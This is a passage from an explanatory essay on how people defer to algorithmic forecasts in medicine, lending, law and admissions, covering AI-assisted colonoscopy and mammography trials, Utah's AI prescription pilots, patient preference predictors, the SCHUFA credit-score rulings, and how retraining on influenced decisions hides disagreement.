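Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that other differences between the periods may remain, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after),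 so the doctors may have missed mostly less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they had it, and after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 percent of examinations before, 39.5 percent with the software and 36.3 percent afterwards. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent. The only statistically significant change was the less experienced doctors' rise while they had the software.

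Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish drop might then come from a temporary habit, such as moving their eyes less across the screen, that fades once the software is gone. But some of the less experienced Norwegians performed very few examinations in the last phase. They had also gained about a year and a half of practice since the first phase, which could hide a loss of skill.

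If the Polish result is right, a hospital that alternates between days with and without a program will overestimate what the program adds. Suppose doctors detect adenomas in 30 percent of examinations with the software. That is nearly eight points above their later unassisted rate of 22.4 percent, but less than two points above their rate before the software arrived. In the earlier formula R(f) = u + w(f − u), the unassisted decision u has changed. A bank has the same problem if it tests its officers on a few files without the forecast after they have spent a year reading forecasts.

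### The Swedish screening trial

The strongest evidence for AI support comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, the program assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Sánchez reports that this cut the reading workload by 44 percent.

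AI-supported screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for the usual method. Both methods cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer, so false alarms were no more common with AI support.

In those percentages, a cancer counted as missed if doctors diagnosed it between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Per 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers and another 1.55 appeared later, so screening found about 80.5 percent of the total. The usual method found 5.0, and another 1.76 appeared later.

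The drop from 1.76 to 1.55 is small enough to be chance. Because the women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have started with about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the AI group. Without the AI, most of the extra cancers found at screening would therefore have appeared after the follow-up ended, or would never have caused trouble. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it doesn't show how much the earlier detection helps.

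These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists in Sweden may well have followed some wrong prompts, but the trial measured the net effect. A program that is usually right can cause new errors and still prevent more than it causes, as the automated aid did in Skitka's simulation.

The workflow also differed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes using a program to replace one of two readers, sort the cases, or assist the radiologist during the reading. Assisting the radiologist involves the most interaction, so it needs careful testing before use. Dratsch's radiologists saw a finished grade before giving their own. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but has to grade the whole mammogram to check a grade. Wording may also matter, since an experiment with emergency calls suggests that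 people resist a biased flag more easily than a biased instruction. The Swedish program both sorted cases and assisted with them, so the trial can't separate the two effects.

A BI-RADS grade is a decision label, so a program trained on past grades would learn to overlook whatever kinds of cancer radiologists habitually miss. A program trained on biopsies and later diagnoses can learn to find some of those cancers. If the Swedish researchers had scored the AI-supported readings by how well they matched the usual ones, the additional cancers would have counted as disagreements and made the method look worse.

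Doctors can't make this check from their own experience, because they see one alert at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. Sánchez reports that researchers compared its alerts with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false.

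### Utah's acne pilot and what agreement can show

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months. It exempts Nolla Health from certain rules without endorsing the company, and forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

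The scheme follows an earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The review thresholds in that pilot are higher, with physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, and it invited the board to examine how often the AI and the physicians agreed.

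That rate is a weak basis for loosening review if the physicians see the AI's choice first. Suppose that, working alone, they would have chosen a different cream for 20 of the first 100 acne patients. If w is 0.8, they switch to the AI's choice for 16 of these, and the agreement rate is 96 percent instead of the 80 percent it would be if w were zero. The state would then be giving more authority to the AI partly because physicians had deferred to it. The rate also doesn't measure whether anyone's skin improved. Two creams may be equally suitable, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error, and a physician and an AI can agree on a cream that doesn't work.

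A high match rate can also mean little when physicians approve nearly every request. If they renew 97 of every 100 prescriptions that patients ask them to renew, a program that approves every request will match them 97 percent of the time. A safety test therefore needs to examine the few refusals. Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI's decisions generally matched physicians' in the first five months, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. Utah has since begun an independent review.

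Even with fully independent reviewers, 100 patients are too few to rule out uncommon harms. If the AI made a dangerous choice for 3 percent of patients, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in the first 100. By the same reasoning, seeing none in 500 patients would rule out rates above about 0.6 percent, but only if the later reviews are as thorough as the first ones. A physician who objects after the fact has to contact a patient who may already be using the cream, and so may let a doubtful choice stand.

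Physicians who review prescriptions before they are issued can still stop obvious mistakes, such as a drug to which the patient has reported an allergy. To learn whether the AI chooses treatments well, Utah would need some cases in which physicians choose before seeing the AI's answer, along with records of how patients' skin responded. Such a test is possible because the agreement allows state-approved auditors to receive de-identified data for statistical validation.

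### Forecasting a patient's wishes

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia may be unable to say anything about treatment, so someone else, usually a relative, has to decide. In many countries that person must follow a standard called substituted judgement. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a 2026 paper on extending forecasts of patients' preferences to children, divides the standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they were able to, and a moral claim that this is the right decision to make.

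Under substituted judgement, a good decision is whatever the patient would have chosen. A forecast of that choice therefore becomes the recommendation, which is good only if the forecast is accurate. In lending, by contrast, a model can accurately forecast that a loan officer will approve a bad loan.

*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments, notes that most people never write down their wishes in an advance directive, and that existing directives often fail to address the situation that arises. Relatives do not reliably know what a patient would want. Researchers can test this by asking people who are still able to choose what they would want in a hypothetical illness, and asking their relatives to predict the answers. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review in which relatives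 were wrong about a third of the time. Some of those errors may arise because patients' own answers can change from week to week, as they did in the kidney experiment.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, sex, religion, education, health, values, experiences and the treatments they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would find patterns in the answers. When a patient lost the ability to choose, doctors would enter the patient's characteristics, and the model would estimate the probability that the patient would want a given treatment. Rid and Wendler argued that, for an average person, the model would predict preferences at least as accurately as relatives do.

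This is a model of the decision-maker, except that its decision labels come from other people's answers to hypothetical questions. The relative would still have to decide whether to follow its output. Suppose the model predicts that 70 percent of people like this patient would refuse a ventilator. If relatives always followed the prediction, 30 of every 100 such patients would die without a treatment they wanted, while if relatives always chose the ventilator, 70 would receive a treatment they would have refused. Which mistake is worse also depends on the patient's values, which a probability of refusal doesn't measure.

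### Autonomy, authenticity and the personal version

Critics of the predictor object that it threatens the patient's autonomy. According to *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, the worry is that a correlation with race, age or income does not reflect the individual's own values, as a medical decision should. A devout 80-year-old may want every possible treatment even if most devout 80-year-olds don't. The survey answers of people who resemble her are at most evidence about her reasons. Hampshire and Hart's distinction between predicting and deciding also applies. The patient would have decided by weighing reasons, and someone who looks up a percentage is not weighing reasons on her behalf.

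Defenders can reply that the patient can't weigh the decision herself, so somebody has to estimate what she would have chosen. Relatives also rely on generalizations about people of her age or faith, or on what they would want themselves. If respecting her means doing what she would have wanted, following an impersonal estimate may respect her more than following a loving relative's less accurate one. The reply is persuasive for a patient who cared mainly about getting the treatment she wanted. Others may care more about who decides, and would rather leave the choice to a daughter even if she gets it wrong and a model would have got it right. Researchers could survey people about that preference too.

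*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) responds to the worry about group data by proposing a tool, the P4, that would use data from the individual patient. The P4 would be a language model trained further on records of what the patient said or did, such as social media posts, so it might pick up the devout 80-year-old's unusual wishes.

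A forecast based on personal data may not express the values the patient really held, because people write for an audience. Someone who jokes online about never wanting to grow old may feel differently in a hospital bed. A fluent answer in the patient's own style could also persuade a family more than the evidence justifies. Relatives can be misled by remembered jokes and half-serious remarks too, but they may know which ones were jokes, and the family can ask them how they know.

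It is also uncertain how much the personal material would add. In the large test of digital twins by Peng and colleagues, extensive information about a person made the models no more accurate than basic facts did. This counts against assuming that more personal data will make a forecast more accurate, though it doesn't refute the P4, since the test did not cover end-of-life choices. The material may also be least useful where families most need it. If a patient wrote at length about life support, relatives can read it themselves, much like an advance directive, but if the patient wrote only about football, the model has to guess.

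The debate continued in 2026, still largely over whether hospitals should use such a tool at all. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the personal approach on the grounds that relatives are often inaccurate and many suffer under the responsibility. It adds that in many of these cases no treatment is medically best, so doctors can't simply fall back on clinical judgement. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* would rather use digital tools to help people make their own decisions. If such tools led people to record their wishes in advance, doctors could follow the patient's own choice, but the tools would not help someone who never used them.

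### Why the patient cannot correct the forecast

A bank that doubts its model can have an officer decide some files without it, but a hospital can't do the same with a model that predicts an incapacitated patient's choice, because the patient can't make the decision. Developers can test the model on people who still have capacity by withholding some of their survey answers and comparing the forecasts with them. This measures how well the model predicts what people say about an imagined illness, but they might choose differently in a real one.

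The hospital's own records show what the relatives and doctors decided, not what the patient would have chosen. If the relatives saw the forecast first, they may have agreed with it out of deference. A predictor retrained on these records would learn what families do after reading its forecasts, even though the records would still describe each decision as the patient's presumed wish.

The patient's outcome also rarely shows whether the forecast was right. If the forecast is "would refuse" and the doctors withhold the ventilator, the patient usually dies, and nobody learns whether the forecast was wrong. If the forecast is "would accept", the patient may recover and be able to speak. But survivors know how the treatment turned out, which they would not have known when choosing. Someone who is glad to be alive might still have refused beforehand, and someone left with a severe disability might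 have accepted.

The errors that do come to light are also all treatments that patients didn't want, because a patient who recovers can say that the treatment was unwanted, but a patient who died without a wanted treatment can't complain. A hospital that adjusted its predictor in response to complaints would therefore make it predict "would refuse" more often, and any new wrong predictions of refusal would go unreported.

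## How far lenders follow the model, and when a score counts as a decision

A lender's records have a gap like the hospital's, because they don't show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. Even a model trained to predict repayment, rather than the underwriters' decisions, depends on those decisions, because the underwriters chose the borrowers it learns from.

### The applicants nobody lent to

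Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The underwriters approve 600, of whom 540 repay, and refuse 400. A model that predicts the underwriters' decisions can learn from all 1,000 files, but a model that predicts repayment has only 600 outcomes to learn from. The repayment rate among approved borrowers is 90 percent, but the rate for all 1,000 applicants could be anywhere from 54 percent, if none of the refused applicants would have repaid, to 94 percent, if all of them would have. Because of this selective labels problem, the bank can't narrow the range from its own records without making an assumption.

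The usual remedy, called reject inference, is to estimate how the refused applicants would have repaid. In a simple version, the analyst fits a model to the 600 loans, predicts repayment for the 400 refused applicants, adds these predictions to the data as if they were real outcomes, and fits the model again. This adds no information about the 400, because the predictions come entirely from the 600. It also assumes that people with the same file repay at the same rate whether or not the bank approved them, which is false if the underwriters used something the file doesn't record.

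For example, suppose 100 of the refused applicants have files like those of approved borrowers who repaid 85 percent of the time. In the earlier example, the bank earned $12,000 on a repaid loan and lost $48,000 on a default. At that repayment rate, lending to all 100 would earn $300,000. But perhaps the underwriters phoned these applicants' employers and got vague answers about their jobs. If only 70 of the 100 would repay, the bank would lose $600,000.

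Analysts can allow for such hidden reasons by assuming that refused applicants default more often than their files suggest. If they default 1.3 times as often, 80.5 percent of these 100 would repay, just above the bank's 80 percent cut-off. If they default 1.5 times as often, 77.5 percent would repay and the bank should go on refusing them. Analysts can't tell from the 600 loans which number is right. If the underwriters' hidden reason was prejudice, the refused applicants might repay more often than their files suggest.

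The bank could check credit records to see how refused applicants repaid other lenders, but these records cover only the people who found a loan elsewhere, perhaps on different terms. It could also lend to a random sample. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 28 repay, it can estimate a repayment rate of 70 percent, give or take about 14 points, but the bank loses $240,000 on the loans. The 12 people who default also end up with damaged credit records.

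### What loan officers add to a score

An underwriter who knows something the file doesn't record has a good reason to depart from a repayment score. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether lenders' discretion helps. They worked with a credit-scoring company whose clients used its machine-generated scores for monthly credit decisions. They gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider on the company's platform that let them incorporate their own judgement into the score.

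The slider led lenders to depart from the recommended credit lines. *Technology is changing lending* (Sutherland, 2021) reports that larger declines in late payment and bigger sales orders followed these departures. The lenders apparently knew something useful about their customers. Access to the slider was random, but lenders chose when to move it. The result therefore supports letting them depart from a score when they see a reason to, but it doesn't suggest that more departures are always better.

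*Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, describes an experiment in car lending that compared algorithmic underwriting with a human process. The algorithm's loans made 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse as the loans became riskier and more complex. The algorithm's advantage was also larger at cut-offs where the underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the lender's.

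One such conflict can make an officer appear to follow a score that the officer has manipulated. A slide presentation of *Rise of the Machines* cites research by Berg and colleagues on officers' incentives to manipulate hard information, such as a stated income, to get applications approved. An officer who earns a commission on each loan might decide to approve an application, then raise the income figure until the score passes. The recorded decision would then match the score, so the match rate would be high even though w, the deference weight, was zero. A lender could check for this by looking for repeated edits to a file, or for scores that bunch just above the cut-off.

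Lenders can also have a financial reason to agree with a model. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) point out in *Calibrated Coarsening* that recommendations from programs such as Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter affect how easily a lender can resell a mortgage. A lender can still make a loan the program doesn't favour, but may have to keep it on its own books. The lender also remains liable for any loan it sells that breaks the rules, even if the program recommended approval, so it has a reason to check favourable recommendations too.

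*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studied a financial technology company that lends to small businesses and whose officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. It found evidence that officers added more to profits when decisions used more soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a data field, such as an impression of the owner. They added less when their interests conflicted with the company's. The share of recommendations that officers override therefore doesn't show whether they defer too much, since a low share may be right for a simple car loan but wrong for a family business with informal accounts.

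### A full score or a yes-or-no signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong also ran an experiment on how lenders should show a score. They recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience and asked each to approve or deny 50 applications, with a bonus of 10 cents for every correct decision. The applications came from Home Credit, a multinational lender that had recorded whether the borrowers repaid on time. An AI model trained on the company's data scored each applicant's chance of repayment from 0 to 100.

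Every participant worked through five sets of ten applications. They saw no score for one set and the full score for another. For the other three, they saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30, 50 or 70.

| Information shown with the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI signal | 67.8% |
| Full score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

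Approving everyone would have been right 66 percent of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82 percent of the time. The full score's two-point advantage over no signal could easily be due to chance. Participants did significantly better with the signal that had a cut-off of 50 than in every other condition, and they decided about 7 percent faster than with the full score.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of deference. If participants switched to the AI's answer in a random share w of their disagreements with it, their accuracy would rise by w times the 14.2-point gap between working alone and always following the AI. That makes w about 0.14 with the full score and 0.42 with the cut-off of 50. In Green and Chen's experiment with risk scores, w was 0.61 for members of the public, so experienced loan specialists may be harder to influence. The results aren't strictly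 comparable, because the loan specialists made yes-or-no decisions and the members of the public gave numerical estimates.

People can decide better when they see less detail about an AI's score, because those who give the AI too little weight then follow it more often. Suppose a specialist thinks an applicant has a 40 percent chance of repaying and the AI's score is 56. A specialist who gives the two equal weight arrives at 48 percent and denies the loan, although the score alone would lead to approval. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50, the specialist has to guess how far above. A guess of 76, the average for such scores in this example, brings the estimate to 58 percent, and the specialist approves the loan.

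That helped here because the participants had no useful information that the AI lacked, so their own judgement could not improve on its predictions and they would have done best to copy it. An officer who has phoned the employer may know something the AI doesn't, and a signal that increases deference could make that officer's decisions worse. The cut-off of 50 also depended on the bonus, which treated a bad approval and a wrong refusal as equally costly. The bank in the earlier example would need a cut-off of 80.

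The selective labels problem affects this experiment too, because Home Credit knew the outcomes only of applicants it had approved. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that this would distort their comparison only if including refused applicants would change how people respond to a full score relative to a coarse one, which they consider unlikely. That seems reasonable, but the AI's 82 percent accuracy may not hold for everyone who applies.

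### The SCHUFA judgment

If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, it is hard to say whether the bank or the company that calculated the score made the decision. This matters under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

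SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

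In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU examined the three conditions in Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. Whether the score had a significant effect depended on the banks, and the Wiesbaden court had found that they refused consumer loans to people with low scores in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

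The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score under the rules for automated decisions. The bank might have to explain the score to the applicant, but it generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

Under the ruling, an agency may produce such a score only if the contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

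This makes the legal status of a score depend on how the lender uses it. SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it sends a score to a bank that refuses everyone below a certain cutoff, but not when it sends the same score to a bank that treats it as a minor factor. The judgment concerned an outside company's prediction of repayment. A bank's own forecast of its officer's choice raises a similar problem, but no third party is involved, so the dispute would more likely be about whether the officer had really taken part in the decision.

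### Explaining a score

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an agency must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit insufficient in an automated assessment. The agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, which did not explain the refusal.

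The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The agency must explain in plain language which of her personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data. For the mortgage applicant in the first example, that might mean saying she would have passed if debt payments took 36 percent of her income instead of 41.

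An agency can't refuse to explain a score simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the agency's interests against the customer's and can check the explanation against the real calculation. That check would have helped in this case, because the customer's favourable report could not have shown her why the phone company refused her.

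### Who has to prove that the score decided

In the SCHUFA judgment, the court did not explain how an applicant could show that a lender had drawn strongly on a score. Hoffmann (2023) noted this within days in *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das „Scoring“* ("Data Protection Limits on Scoring"). German courts then disagreed about what proof was needed, as PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes. A regional court in Bayreuth presumed that a score influences a lender that pays for it, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the applicant €3,000. Higher courts in Nuremberg and Munich required specific proof that the score had determined the individual decision, which applicants can rarely provide because they don't see the lender's internal records.

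On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for applicants to establish that a company relied decisively on their SCHUFA score. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* ("Information about the SCHUFA Score"), explains that an applicant now has to show only that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that an unfavourable contract decision came at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on that presumption. German banks have a legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves, but the court said this duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

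The ruling also limited the right to an explanation. The applicant had received a table in which his estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent across requests from the same bank, with no explanation for the differences. The court held that SCHUFA would have to address such obvious discrepancies and explain how it weighted the types of data, but only if a company had relied decisively on a score in a decision about him. It sent the case back to a court in Dresden.

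Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency Only Once It Hurts"), objects that people can now examine the calculation only after being refused a loan or a flat. This limit follows from the CJEU's reasoning, since a score that no lender has used hasn't yet determined any outcome. But the objection has force, because an explanation that arrives after the landlord has chosen another tenant may be of little use. Before then, people can still ask what personal data an agency holds and have mistakes in it corrected.

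Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. According to DSK's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, the section adds an exception to the ban on automated decisions. A score can therefore count as a decision and still be lawful, but agencies need a separate legal basis for processing the data.

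### Measuring how strongly a lender draws on a score

The Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse almost everyone with a low score is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems, because the banks might have refused many of those applicants anyway. Suppose a bank refuses 96 of 100 applicants whose scores are below its cut-off. If its officers would have refused 90 of those 96 without seeing the score, perhaps because the missed payments were already in the file, the score changed six decisions. If they would have refused only 40, it changed 56, even though the refusal rate is the same.

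The deference weight alone doesn't show whether a score counts as a decision either. In the first case, the officers refused six of the ten applicants they would have approved without the score, so w is 0.60. In the second, they refused 56 of 60 such applicants, so w is 0.93. Both weights are high, but if a low score never turns a refusal into an approval, the chance that the score caused a particular refusal is 6 in 96, or about 6 percent, in the first case and 56 in 96, or about 58 percent, in the second. A court could reasonably use w to assess how a bank uses scores in general, and the share of refusals the score caused to assess what happened to one applicant.

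Both calculations require decisions made without the score. A bank could withhold the score from a random sample of files, or have officers record an estimate before they see it. Dreyfuss and Hoong collected estimates both before and after the second piece of information in most of their cases, and found that asking for the earlier estimate had no systematic effect on the final decisions. That suggests a bank could use early estimates to measure deference without changing it much, at least over a short period.

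If a bank has kept no such records, a court could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. Suppose the bank approves 85 percent of applicants who score 80 and 8 percent of those who score 79. A one-point difference in score reflects almost no difference in ability to repay, so the cut-off must account for most of the gap of 77 percentage points. This test would miss a bank that gradually gives the score more weight at lower scores. It would also be unreliable if officers had edited incomes to lift favoured applicants above the cut-off.

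The Federal Court's presumption requires none of this. But if a bank requests a score for every application, a score will precede every refusal, including refusals the score did nothing to cause. SCHUFA then needs evidence that the score wasn't decisive, and most of it is in the banks' files. The ruling therefore gives credit agencies a reason to ask their clients to record what officers would have decided without the score.

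PayTechLaw advises lenders who don't want a score to count as decisive to document an overall assessment in which the score plays only a supporting role, possibly with human involvement. A bank could respond by having an officer sign every refusal. But if approvals still fell from 85 to 8 percent at the cut-off, the signatures would not be evidence that officers had weighed anything besides the score.

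## Retraining on decisions the model has influenced

A bank's developers usually build the next model from the same files that could show how far its officers rely on the forecasts. If the officers moved towards last year's forecasts, this year's model learns from decisions that partly reflect those forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak call this an "ML model feedback loop". Their definition also covers validation data, the past cases on which developers test a model. Testing the new model on held-back files won't reveal the problem, because the old model influenced those decisions too.

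### The loop in one equation

Sentencing makes a convenient example because a sentence is a number. Suppose judges have long given 20 months for a certain kind of burglary, and a model trained on their sentences forecasts 20. The judges then come to believe that 30 months is right. If j is a judge's own view, f the forecast and w the deference weight, the recorded sentence is

d = (1 − w)j + wf

After each round of cases, the developers retrain the model on the latest sentences, so the next forecast equals the last recorded sentence. When w is 0.8, the first sentence is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 months.

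| Round | Forecast | Recorded sentence | True gap (j − f) | Gap in the records (d − f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 22 | 23.6 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 23.6 | 24.88 | 6.4 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 24.88 | 25.90 | 5.12 | 1.02 |

In the first round the judges disagree with the forecast by 10 months, but the recorded difference is 2 months, which an administrator could easily mistake for ordinary error. As with the loan amounts earlier, the recorded difference is 1 − w times the true one.

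Each round multiplies the true gap by w, so after n rounds it is 10 × wⁿ months. It has halved when wⁿ = 0.5, which gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln w

The gap halves in about 3 rounds at a w of 0.8 and 13.5 rounds at 0.95. If w is 1, the gap never shrinks. At the 0.61 that Green and Chen measured in their experiment with risk scores, it would halve in about 1.5 rounds. For a court that retrains once a year, each round is a year.

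If the court never retrained the model, the forecast would stay at 20 and the recorded sentence at 22 for as long as the judges kept deferring, so retraining doesn't cause the delay. Retraining lets the forecast catch up, but only as fast as the judges' own views get into the records.

### Disagreement fades from the records

Deference hides differences between judges too. Suppose three judges favour 24, 30 and 36 months for identical burglaries, and all three read a forecast of 20. With w at 0.8, they impose 20.8, 22 and 23.2 months, so the range falls from 12 months to 2.4. In general, the spread of decisions on like cases is multiplied by 1 − w, because the forecast adds the same amount to every sentence and each judge's own view is weighted by only 1 − w.

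A model trained on these sentences will learn from data in which the judges appear to nearly agree. The judge who favours 36 months will see no sentence above 23.2 months when looking up colleagues' decisions in similar cases, and may conclude that 36 is eccentric, even though another judge favours 30. If the court also used the spread of recorded sentences to set its alerts for unusual ones, the range that avoids an alert would shrink to a fifth of what the judges' own views would justify.

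The same thing happens with yes-or-no decisions. Suppose 70 percent of loan officers would approve a certain file and the screen shows "approve". If 80 percent of the officers who would have declined it switch, the bank records a 94 percent approval rate. The next model can accurately predict that 94 percent of officers will approve such a file, and an officer with doubts will read that as a near-consensus.

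In this simple model, the spread shrinks once and then stays the same, because the judges bring their own views to each new round. It would keep shrinking if the judges started basing those views on the compressed records.

### What the equation leaves out

The equation assumes that w is constant, that the judges' own view stays at 30, that the cases don't change, and that the model learns the average sentence perfectly. None of these assumptions is quite true. In the earlier examples of software that issues alerts, w changed with the size of the disagreement. The judges' own view may also change, as the Polish endoscopists' unassisted detection rate seems to have done. If reading forecasts lowers that view, theforecast and the view meet somewhere between 20 and 30, and part of the change is permanently lost.

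The equation also assumes that developers retrain only on the latest round, but many keep every file. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analysed a loop of the same form and showed that keeping old data greatly slows it, because each new round makes up a smaller share of a growing pool. Suppose the court starts with one round's worth of old sentences and adds an equal number every round. If the judges ignored the forecast, the gap would halve in a single round. With w at 0.8, halving the gap takes about 45 rounds, compared with 3 when the court discards old files. Keeping more data helps when the standard is stable, but after the standard changes, decisions made under the old one outweigh the new ones for a long time.

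### GRADE

The computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin came close to building this whole loop. By 2013 it was receiving almost three times as many PhD applications as in the early 1990s, when it began requiring at least two reviewers to read every file. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe the program they built to reduce this work. They trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, with the committee's decision to admit or reject as the label. For each new applicant, GRADE estimated the probability that the committee would admit them and converted it into a score from 0 to 5, the scale the reviewers used. It also commented on the strongest and weakest parts of the file, as a human reviewer would.

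In 2012 Waters and Miikkulainen tested GRADE without showing reviewers its output. It still had some influence, because a file received no second reading if GRADE and the first reviewer both favoured rejection. In 2013 the committee received the scores. Of 588 applicants, GRADE rated 27 as likely admissions, 148 as possible and 413 as likely rejections. Reviewers had to read only the middle group in full. They quickly checked the other files for information the program couldn't use, such as publications and awards. A reviewer who disagreed with the score did a full review, but one who agreed didn't need to enter a score.

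The department then ranked the applicants by human score where there was one and by GRADE's score where there wasn't. When Waters and Miikkulainen compared reviewers with GRADE, they treated a reviewer who agreed after a check as having given GRADE's score. Suppose a professor would have given an applicant 3.2 after a full reading, sees GRADE's 2.5, and agrees that the applicant should not get in. The record then shows two scores of 2.5. The form's design makes w equal 1 for such files, whatever score the professor would have given. Of the 588 files, 362 received only a check.

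Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that the 2013 review took 145 hours, compared with about 549 under the old process, a reduction of 74 percent. The estimate leaves out 150 extra reviews by committee members who ignored the chair's instructions. At the reported average of 20 minutes each, including these reviews would bring the total to about 195 hours and the reduction to about 64 percent.

GRADE's accuracy is harder to judge. The committee admitted 92 applicants and rejected 496 (the published count of 546 rejections is an error). GRADE matched 87.1 percent of these decisions, but predicting a rejection every time would have matched 84.4 percent. Waters and Miikkulainen put more weight on GRADE's ability to identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no false rejections. But a false rejection here means an applicant whom GRADE would have rejected and the committee admitted,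 and the committee had seen GRADE's scores. If a low score led the committee to reject a good applicant, that would count as a correct prediction. The 2012 decisions would have been a better test because the reviewers had scored those files without seeing GRADE's output.

Waters and Miikkulainen expected GRADE to improve as each year's decisions gave it more training data, and suggested that future committees could then quickly check a larger share of files instead of reading them. The loop would undermine this plan, because a rejection after a quick check would enter the data as one more example of the committee's judgement. The retrained model would match such decisions more closely, which would seem to justify more checking and so raise w further.

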